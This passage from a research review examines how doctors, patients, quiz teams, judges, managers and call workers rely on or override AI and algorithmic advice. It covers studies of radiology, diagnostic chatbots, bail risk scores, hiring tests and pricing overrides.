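The trust ratings mostly followed agreement. Clinicians gave an average of 7.6 when they shared the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not, a gap about ten times as large as the change that came with explanations. They trusted the system no less on images where it announced that it was uncertain. A score that depends so much on whether the system agrees with the doctor, and so little on the system's own doubts, can't show whether the doctor's trust is well placed. (Lu and Yin's speed-dating participants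 judged their model in much the same way.)

A later experiment makes the accuracy result less certain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each and found that explanations raised accuracy by a significant 2.8 points over unexplained advice. The true effect for this type of system may be a point or two, which is too small for one study to measure reliably. A gain of that size would be worthwhile in cancer diagnosis, but doctors could gain much more by accepting more of the system's correct diagnoses.

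### From saying to using

Whether people would choose a system is separate from how they rate it. In *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues studied predictions of which jokes someone will find funny, a task that ought to favour people. According to *It's No Joke*, an online account of the research, the study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. A recommender system predicted people's tastes better than strangers, friends or family did, yet people were reluctant to rely on it.

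Yeomans and colleagues attribute this reluctance partly to people thinking they understand how a person picks a joke better than how a computer does. If that is right, explaining a recommender should make people more willing to use it. But in this account their willingness depends on feeling that they understand, and Ostinelli's participants got that feeling from an explanation they had not read. The same feeling could make people just as willing to use a recommender that makes poor recommendations.

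Even sincere preferences may not carry over into behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events, offered them advice and let them revise their forecasts. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. When they could also choose a hybrid of the two, they preferred it for both topics. These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended on how close the advice was to their first forecast and how confident the adviser seemed compared with themselves.

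The preferences also guided people's choice of adviser. In two further experiments, *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice* (2025) had people pick an adviser before they saw any advice. They tended to pick the hybrid, but those who did revised their forecasts no differently from those who picked another source, and having the choice did not make forecasts more accurate. A survey of which adviser people would rather use may therefore correctly predict which one they pick without predicting whether they will follow its advice.

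People under-used advice whatever its source. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, summarises three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average. Charging for advice had a larger effect than changing its source. In the 2025 experiments, people who had to pay asked for advice more selectively and gained more accuracy from it when they did ask, perhaps because they bought it when they were ready to use it.

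Some researchers measure what people do instead of asking for ratings. In *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, Gai and Klesse ran six experiments, two of them in the field, on the line of text that tells customers why they are seeing a recommendation. They measured how often customers clicked on the same suggestion when it came with "People who like this also like…" or "Similar to this item". The first wording can backfire when it draws attention to users who seem different from the customer. According to the American Marketing Association's *the science behind recommended for you* (2019), customers avoided recommendations based on other users when cues such as age and gender suggested that those users were unlike them.

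*How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics* (2024) cites similar evidence from education. Barria-Pineda and colleagues found that explanations led students to engage more with recommended learning material and to succeed more often. Clicks and engagement are better evidence than a stated intention to use something, but these suggestions are easy to try. People can click on an article without giving up their own judgement, unlike a doctor who accepts a diagnosis they disagree with.

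Trust can also change while people use a system. Nourani and colleagues describe an experiment by Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf in which people who saw explanations tended to trust a system more at the start, while those who saw none lost trust as they used it. A single trust rating would therefore depend on when the researcher asked for it.

None of the trust experiments described above recorded whether people returned to a system voluntarily. The closest is the study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had been free to adjust a model were more likely to choose it again. But they made this choice right after their first ten forecasts, and the study tested control over the output, not explanations.

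A direct test would give two groups of professionals the same accurate system for several months, with explanations for only one group, and let everyone choose whether to use it. The researchers would ask people to rate their trust in the system after the first day, then log how often each person opened it and whether they followed its correct and incorrect recommendations. If first-day trust predicted use in the third month, questionnaires would be a reasonable substitute for months of logging. If explanations raised the ratings but left the logs unchanged, designers who rely on such surveys would be choosing explanations because people like them, even though they don't change how people use the system. The researchers would also need to record the outcome of each case, because more use is an improvement only where the system is right more often than people were without it.

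## Experiments with doctors, patients and expert teams

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers with little skill at the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. They may have rejected good advice because they didn't know enough to recognise it. Skilled people could be better at recognising good advice, or they could reject more of it because they trust their own judgement more. Experiments with doctors and competitive quiz players can test these possibilities. In a large trial of medical chatbots, members of the public judged the kind of symptoms they might one day have.

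### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, revised from a 2023 working paper), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible problem, they gave the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In some cases they saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

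The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In one, 159 radiologists assessed different patients under each condition. In another, 33 assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The remaining 35 assessed each patient without the AI and then again with it. In the last two versions, the researchers could measure how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed when the AI's probability was shown.

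Most of these problems have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart. On these, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an 85% chance of ranking a patient with the problem above one without it. Statistically combining the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's would have raised that chance to 88%.

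Yet access to the AI did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, while access to clinical history cut their average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities did move the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered the AI inaccurate and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

The radiologists' average performance stayed flat because gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. They improved when the AI gave a very low probability of a problem and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Giving the AI too little weight would only have made their gains smaller, so some other mistake must have caused the losses.

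### Counting the same evidence twice

To find that mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

log odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without the AI

The odds are the chance that the patient has the problem divided by the chance that they don't. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a ratio, which is how common the AI's reading is among patients with the problem divided by how common it is among patients without it. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI adds to what they already know.

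The radiologists had a d of 0.88 and a b of only 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. The 0.26 multiplies the strength of the evidence, so it is not a weight of advice. On its own, this error is fairly harmless, because any decision the radiologists change is likely to improve.

The radiologists' more damaging error was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. An invented example shows how this can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain problem, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50%. For patients the radiologist puts at 50%, the AI usually gives about 50% if the problem is present and 30% if it is absent. This time it gives 30%, which should lower the radiologist's estimate. But a radiologist who forgets that the AI has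 analysed the same shadow compares its 30% with the 10% for patients in general, and takes it as further evidence of the problem. With the weights above, the estimate rises from 50% to 59%.

The real answers followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own after seeing it, where a perfect combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by what treating the AI as independent would do to each:

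| Result of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A move in the right direction, no larger than it should be | 25% | −0.095 |
| A move in the right direction, but larger than it should be | 52% | +0.032 |
| A move in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The error averaged 0.22, measured as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no). Weighted by their shares, the three changes nearly cancel out, which matches the flat average. Like the shop manager who averages two forecasts, these radiologists combined two opinions without considering what information appeared in only one of them.

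The exact weight is less certain than the pattern. In a version of the formula that assumes radiologists do allow for the overlap, b is 0.53. That version fits the answers worse, but it suggests that part of the low weight could be a crude correction, since giving evidence little weight reduces the harm from counting it twice. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

They also worked out who should decide each case if radiologists keep making these mistakes. The best arrangement is to assign nearly every case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, radiologists should decide about half the cases if missing a cloudy area is serious enough, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, it would be worth showing them the AI's prediction far more often.

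Some radiologists did benefit from AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) re-analysed data from the same 227 radiologists on a broader set of 15 findings, where the AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. Radiologists one standard deviation higher on this measure gained an extra half a percentage point (p = 0.026), about the same as the average gain. People who know how often they are wrong should find it easier to judge when to defer to the AI. However, the result is a correlation, and it narrowly misses statistical significance when every radiologist is weighted equally (p = 0.054).

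The AI was an academic model from 2019. One of the experiments ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). A radiologist who gave the same low weight to a more accurate model would miss out on a larger gain in accuracy.

### A chatbot that outscored the doctors using it

How a doctor uses the tool matters much more with a chatbot than with a probability shown beside an X-ray, because the doctor has to decide what to ask and has more to read. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and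 against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the whole answer.

Doctors' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. Doctors with the chatbot could therefore have scored about 16 points higher, but they gained very little from using it.

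The estimate for GPT-4 alone is based on three attempts at each case, and GPT-4's lead over the doctors who worked without it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because answers earned points for each finding listed for or against a diagnosis, and doctors in a hurry may leave boxes empty that a model would fill in.

The gap still needs explaining, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the usual explanations. One is that the doctors prompted the chatbot poorly. They had no training in how to question it, and nine of the 25 in that group had used it at most once before. If they left out half the case or asked a narrow question, they may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%. Another is that they saw good answers but did not read them properly. All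 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, but the transcripts don't show what they read. A third is that they settled on a diagnosis while reading the case and then dismissed suggestions that contradicted it.

Only the last of these is strictly under-reliance. The doctors did not record a first answer before using the chatbot, so the trial could not measure how often this happened.

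### Changing how doctors consult the model

If poor prompting was the main obstacle, doctors should do much better when they don't have to write a prompt. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same six cases and scoring with 70 other doctors. The doctors pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions to produce its own diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's and comment on both. One group used it from the start. The other group answered alone first, then pasted in those answers with the case and revised them.

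| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI after the doctor's answer | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI from the start | – | 85% | 87–90% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that worked alone before consulting the AI, so some of that group's rise to 82% may come from having a second look. The result for AI alone is a range because the paper gives different figures in different places. Both groups with AI did significantly better than 75%, and neither did significantly worse than the AI alone.

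This makes it unlikely that doctors stubbornly reject whatever a chatbot suggests, since they took up much of what it offered when shown a complete answer. But Everett and colleagues changed several things at once, any of which could have helped. A facilitator demonstrated the procedure, the model commented on the doctor's reasoning, and only six of the 70 doctors had never used generative AI. None of these is training in how to write better prompts, so the trial doesn't show how much that training alone would help.

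When the doctor answered first, the model apparently did not analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, although it had been instructed to. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's first diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. The model's agreement may therefore not be an independent second opinion. Consulting the model raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of these cases and lowered it in 8%.

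In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The team includes researchers from the earlier studies of dermatologists' trust. The doctors answered each question, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Recording the first answers makes it possible to count how often doctors rejected the model's advice.

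The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. The published counts imply that the model was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors achieved about 70% of the improvement they would have gained by always copying it. They switched to the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where only the model was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where only they were right.

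In signal detection terms, the doctors had a discrimination of 0.74 and almost no response bias, so they leaned neither towards the model nor against it. But when only one of the two was right, it was the model in 78% of cases, so doctors who knew this should have leaned towards accepting its answers. Skilled people can therefore under-use a model without being biased against it, if they treat a disagreement as equally likely to go either way when the model is right more often.

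The doctors' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported the model's answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Convincing sources may make doctors accept both right and wrong answers, but this result can't establish that, because every doctor saw sources and the doctors judged whether those sources were supportive. Someone who already finds an answer plausible may read a vague passage as support for it. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to show the same answer with and without its sources.

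### Facts left out and answers not taken up

Unlike these doctors, patients who consult a chatbot don't have their case written up for them. They must decide which symptoms to mention, and then which suggestion to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in a trial led from Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read scenarios as if they were the patient, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had to use a different language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

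On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Counting how often a relevant condition came up during the conversations shows where the models' knowledge got lost:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
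|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The drop of about 26 points between the first two rows happened before users had any correct suggestion to reject. Much of it probably occurred because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models' answers also contributed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

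The further drop of at least 34 points came after the right condition had appeared on the screen. This is closer to under-reliance, but users usually had to choose among suggestions rather than accept or reject one correct recommendation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Users' final answers were correct 39% of the time, so users were hardly better than chance at picking from the list. Since the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, users would have scored about 69% by copying down everything the model mentioned, although a real patient with such a list would still not know which condition to worry about.

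Choosing what to do matters more to a patient than naming the condition, but the models were less accurate at it. On their own, they chose the right action in 56% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

These two kinds of loss need different remedies. A chatbot could recover missing facts by asking the right questions, as a doctor does, but persuading users to trust it more would not recover them. For the second loss, the chatbot would need to identify its most likely suggestion and explain the choice. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would miss much of the problem. The models in the trial date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams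 would not show that they do.

### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

People with a lot of practice at judging whether an answer is right have the lowest rates of under-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (May 2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams. On some questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI's answers were right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, more often than if they had always picked the better of their two AI systems (78%).

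Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their 998 chances for help and abandoned 1.7% of their 666 correct answers. A chance for help was a case in which the team was wrong and a right answer appeared somewhere in the AI systems' output. No decision can belong to both groups, but the two totals add up to 1,664 and the study reports only 1,440 decisions, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

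They also look very low beside the dermatology doctors' figures:

| | Kept a wrong answer when a right one was available | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology doctors | 61 of 171 (36%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Quiz teams, all cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Quiz teams, when neither AI backed their answer | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Quiz players may well be better than the doctors at using advice, but much of the difference in the headline figures comes from which cases were counted. In 820 of the 998 chances for help, the quiz team was unsure of its answer or had none, so it gave up nothing by switching. When teams were confident, they missed 16.9% of their chances for help. In 604 of the 666 cases in which the team was right, at least one AI agreed, so the team had little reason to change its answer. The doctors had to choose an option on every question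 and saw only one model.

A second AI could make teams much more likely to keep a wrong answer. In 31 cases, one AI gave the right answer while the other repeated the team's wrong one, and the teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%), about half of all the missed chances. With so few cases the exact rate is uncertain, but it is far above the 2.0% for cases where neither AI gave the team's answer. The teams' reaction was not foolish, since two people who reach the same answer independently have more reason to believe it. But two language models can share mistakes with each other and with their users, so a team that counts an AI's agreement as independent support makes the same error as the radiologists.

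On other questions, the AI systems could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early, whereas Dietvorst's participants tended to give up on an algorithm too soon. The early ones often came about ten questions too soon in a game of twenty. When their two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at first, rising to 75% as the tournaments went on. Unlike many doctors, they could keep comparing an AI's answers with the correct ones.

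### No patients, no lawsuits

The doctors in these experiments treated no patients and couldn't be sued for a wrong answer. Liability could make doctors accept more advice, for fear of having to explain why they overruled a machine that turned out to be right, or reject more of it, because they are responsible whatever the machine recommends. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

Lack of effort is a less serious worry, at least for the radiologists. They were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The people in the Oxford-led trial had less reason to try hard, since they were paid £2.25 and did not have the symptoms they were describing. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well.

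Participants also knew that researchers were studying how they used AI, and the procedure often made them use it more carefully than they otherwise might. The doctors in Chanda's study had to judge every source before they could answer again, whereas a busy doctor in practice may not open any. The doctors in Everett's study had volunteered for research on AI, and before it began, 91% were open to using AI for complex cases.

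An hour-long experiment also can't show what happens once the tool is familiar. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. The rate also varied widely between radiologists, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them.

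## Records of algorithms used at work: courts, shops, warehouses and hiring

The rate at which radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected the AI's findings doesn't show how often they were right to do so. Records from courts, shops and employers have the same gap. These records cover thousands of real decisions by people who do the job every day, which few laboratory experiments can match. But to judge an override, researchers need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation, and they usually can't find out.

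### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions show the problem. In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, but a judge decides. When a judge releases someone despite a recommendation to detain, the court eventually learns whether that person missed a court date or was arrested again. It can't learn what a defendant would have done if the judge rejects a recommendation to release, because the defendant stays in jail.

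Suppose a judge detains 100 defendants with low risk scores, and researchers want to know whether the judge saw something in those cases that the score didn't include. They can't treat the 100 as if they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, because that assumes the judge saw nothing extra.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Because the records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they first considered two extremes, that none would have misbehaved or that all would have. Under these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

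To narrow this range, they used the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges more or less at random. Judges on the same shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release nearly all of them. These lenient judges' results show how the people stricter judges detain would probably have behaved. For example, suppose 11% of released defendants misbehave when judges release 80%, and 12% when judges release 90%. Extending the line to 100% suggests a rate of 13% for all defendants, including those most judges detain.

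Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, which gave them the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at different release rates. They could then compare a judge who released 85% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 85% with the lowest scores. Because the release rates match, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being stricter than its designers.

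### Judges who overrule a risk score

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. An estimated 90% of them did worse than the algorithm at their own release rate (standard error 6 points). About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). The published averages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 defendants:

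| Who decides | Released | Misconduct rate among those released | Defendants who misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, with the algorithm's advice | 830 | 15.9% | 132 |
| Algorithm, at the judges' release rates | 830 | 13.5% | 112 |
| Nobody (everyone goes free) | 1,000 | 14.7% | 147 |

Releasing everyone would free 170 more people than the judges did and add only about 15 cases of misconduct. By this estimate, about 9% of the people whom judges detained would have misbehaved, compared with 16% of those they released. The estimate for releasing everyone has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the rate among detained defendants could be as high as 20%. Even that would be a poor result for judges trying to detain the riskiest people, because it is only four points above the rate among those they released.

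These judges under-used the algorithm as a group, but an estimated 10% of them did better than it. Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between them. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others. Of the personal characteristics that Angelova and colleagues checked, including experience, sex and political affiliation, only a past career in law enforcement predicted worse performance. With that many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

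A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges are so noisy that Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as "high-skill" unless they were at least 90% sure the judge did worse than the algorithm. Some "high-skill" judges may well do worse than the algorithm.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers never learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training, so they wanted workers who would stay longer. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

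The test reached different locations at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues looked at 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

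Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job durations about 6% shorter. Moving from managers at the 90th percentile for exceptions to those at the 10th would lengthen job durations by roughly 15%.

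Managers were not assigned their exception rates at random, and some may have had weaker green applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled in the missing outcomes by following applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons may make the test look better than it is, because passed-over applicants who were eventually hired are probably better than those who never were.

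The records also leave out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. This was less likely in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at those months.

### Blocking overrides at random

A company can observe the missing outcome if it lets some overrides go ahead and blocks others at random. Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, did this with prices. Its algorithm sets discounts separately for each country, and managers who specialise in one type of clothing can replace them with a deeper discount that applies everywhere. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company recorded the managers' discounts but did not apply them to a random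 share of products. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products over 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the half of the managers' discounts that had the worst results in Zalando's own forecasts. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because these products made almost no profit with the managers' discounts.

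The second experiment covered around 650,000 products over 13 days and blocked discounts of every kind. Among products that managers had tried to discount, blocking cut revenue by 38% but did not detectably change profit. Blocking the half of the managers' overrides that the forecasts rated more highly reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though not significantly. Zalando could therefore earn more by screening its managers' overrides than by accepting or refusing them all.

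Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount. Managers often cut a price because they expect to be left with unsold stock, and the benefit of clearing it might come only at the end of the season.

Two experiments with spare-parts sellers gave opposite results. In one, reported in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, increasing it for products in their growth stage but reducing it for mature and declining ones.

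*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested a different kind of override, in which merchants changed the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm and the algorithm then calculated the stock. This increased profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. Similarly, a shop manager might add 60 to the forecast because of a street festival and leave the rest of the calculation to the model. But the two experiments may differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from them that changing the input is always better than changing the output.

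The gain also came mostly from a small share of the products. The second experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Judging by Kesavan and colleagues' appendix, the top-earning tenth of products accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. In the third and fourth lowest tenths, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed about four in five forecasts whether the product earned a lot or a little. They could have kept the original forecasts for many of the less profitable products without losing any of the benefit.

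Demand forecasts are easier to evaluate than stocking decisions or prices, because researchers can compare the original and adjusted forecasts with later sales. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially if they were large.

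### Call workers and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of how child-welfare workers respond to wrong algorithmic scores. The county's hotline uses an algorithm to score each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. The highest scores for the risk that a child will be removed from home carry a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to dismiss those cases. For some time after the tool's launch in August 2016, the fault fed it wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low.

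In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
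| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | Around 30% |

Workers investigated twice as many reports when a middling score should have been higher. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families whose displayed scores were in the same range, which suggests that the workers were right to investigate. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

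The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They could still read the county's records, which held the correct information, and most had presumably learned to use them before the tool existed. A worker who read the records and barely looked at the score would also have made decisions that matched the correct score better than the faulty one. Those decisions would still have protected children from the fault, but they wouldn't show that the worker could recognise bad advice.

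The tool seemed to change what workers did. Among cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. But the later rate was about the same whether the tool had shown a high score or one far too low, which is hard to explain if the displayed score caused the rise. De-Arteaga and colleagues could only study past decisions, so they could not test what workers would have done with a different score.

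The correct score is also only a prediction, and nobody visits a family whose report the county dismisses. The study therefore shows that workers resisted the faulty scores, but not that they were better at finding children in danger than the algorithm when it worked correctly. Access to the records probably mattered most, because a new employee who saw only the score would have had nothing to check it against.

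### Reasons for overriding that are not distrust

A record of an override doesn't show why someone made it. Zalando's managers told interviewers that they sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked. But people also override algorithms they trust, and researchers have found ways to detect several of their reasons.

**Private information.** To test whether judges knew something useful that the algorithm didn't, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they used must have helped. The worse judges did worse than their own model, which suggests that the extra information mostly made their decisions less consistent. For example, they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which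 another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

Kesavan and colleagues used a different test with the spare-parts forecasts. If merchants' adjustments are based on useful information, they should be higher when the algorithm's forecast is too low than when it is too high. The merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance to the forecasts but removed about 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors. The accuracy gains came mainly from growing products, which made up 3% of the range. Merchants cut the average squared error on these by about 60% and made almost no difference to established products. This fits the idea that people help most where the algorithm has little sales history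 to learn from.

An override that looks like a mistake may serve a purpose the researchers didn't measure. A manager might hire someone who will leave the job soon because that person is very productive. Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison counting only violent crimes, then only missed court dates, and then with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the poor results either.

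These checks can rule out only the goals that researchers think of. They are more convincing for bail, where judges are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, than for hiring, where a manager might prefer pleasant colleagues or people with shared interests. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were "biased or mistaken", but their data can't distinguish managers who want the wrong thing from those who misjudge applicants.

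Judges risk blame when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can see when they have detained someone who would not have committed one. A recommendation to release gives judges some protection, because they can say that they followed the algorithm.

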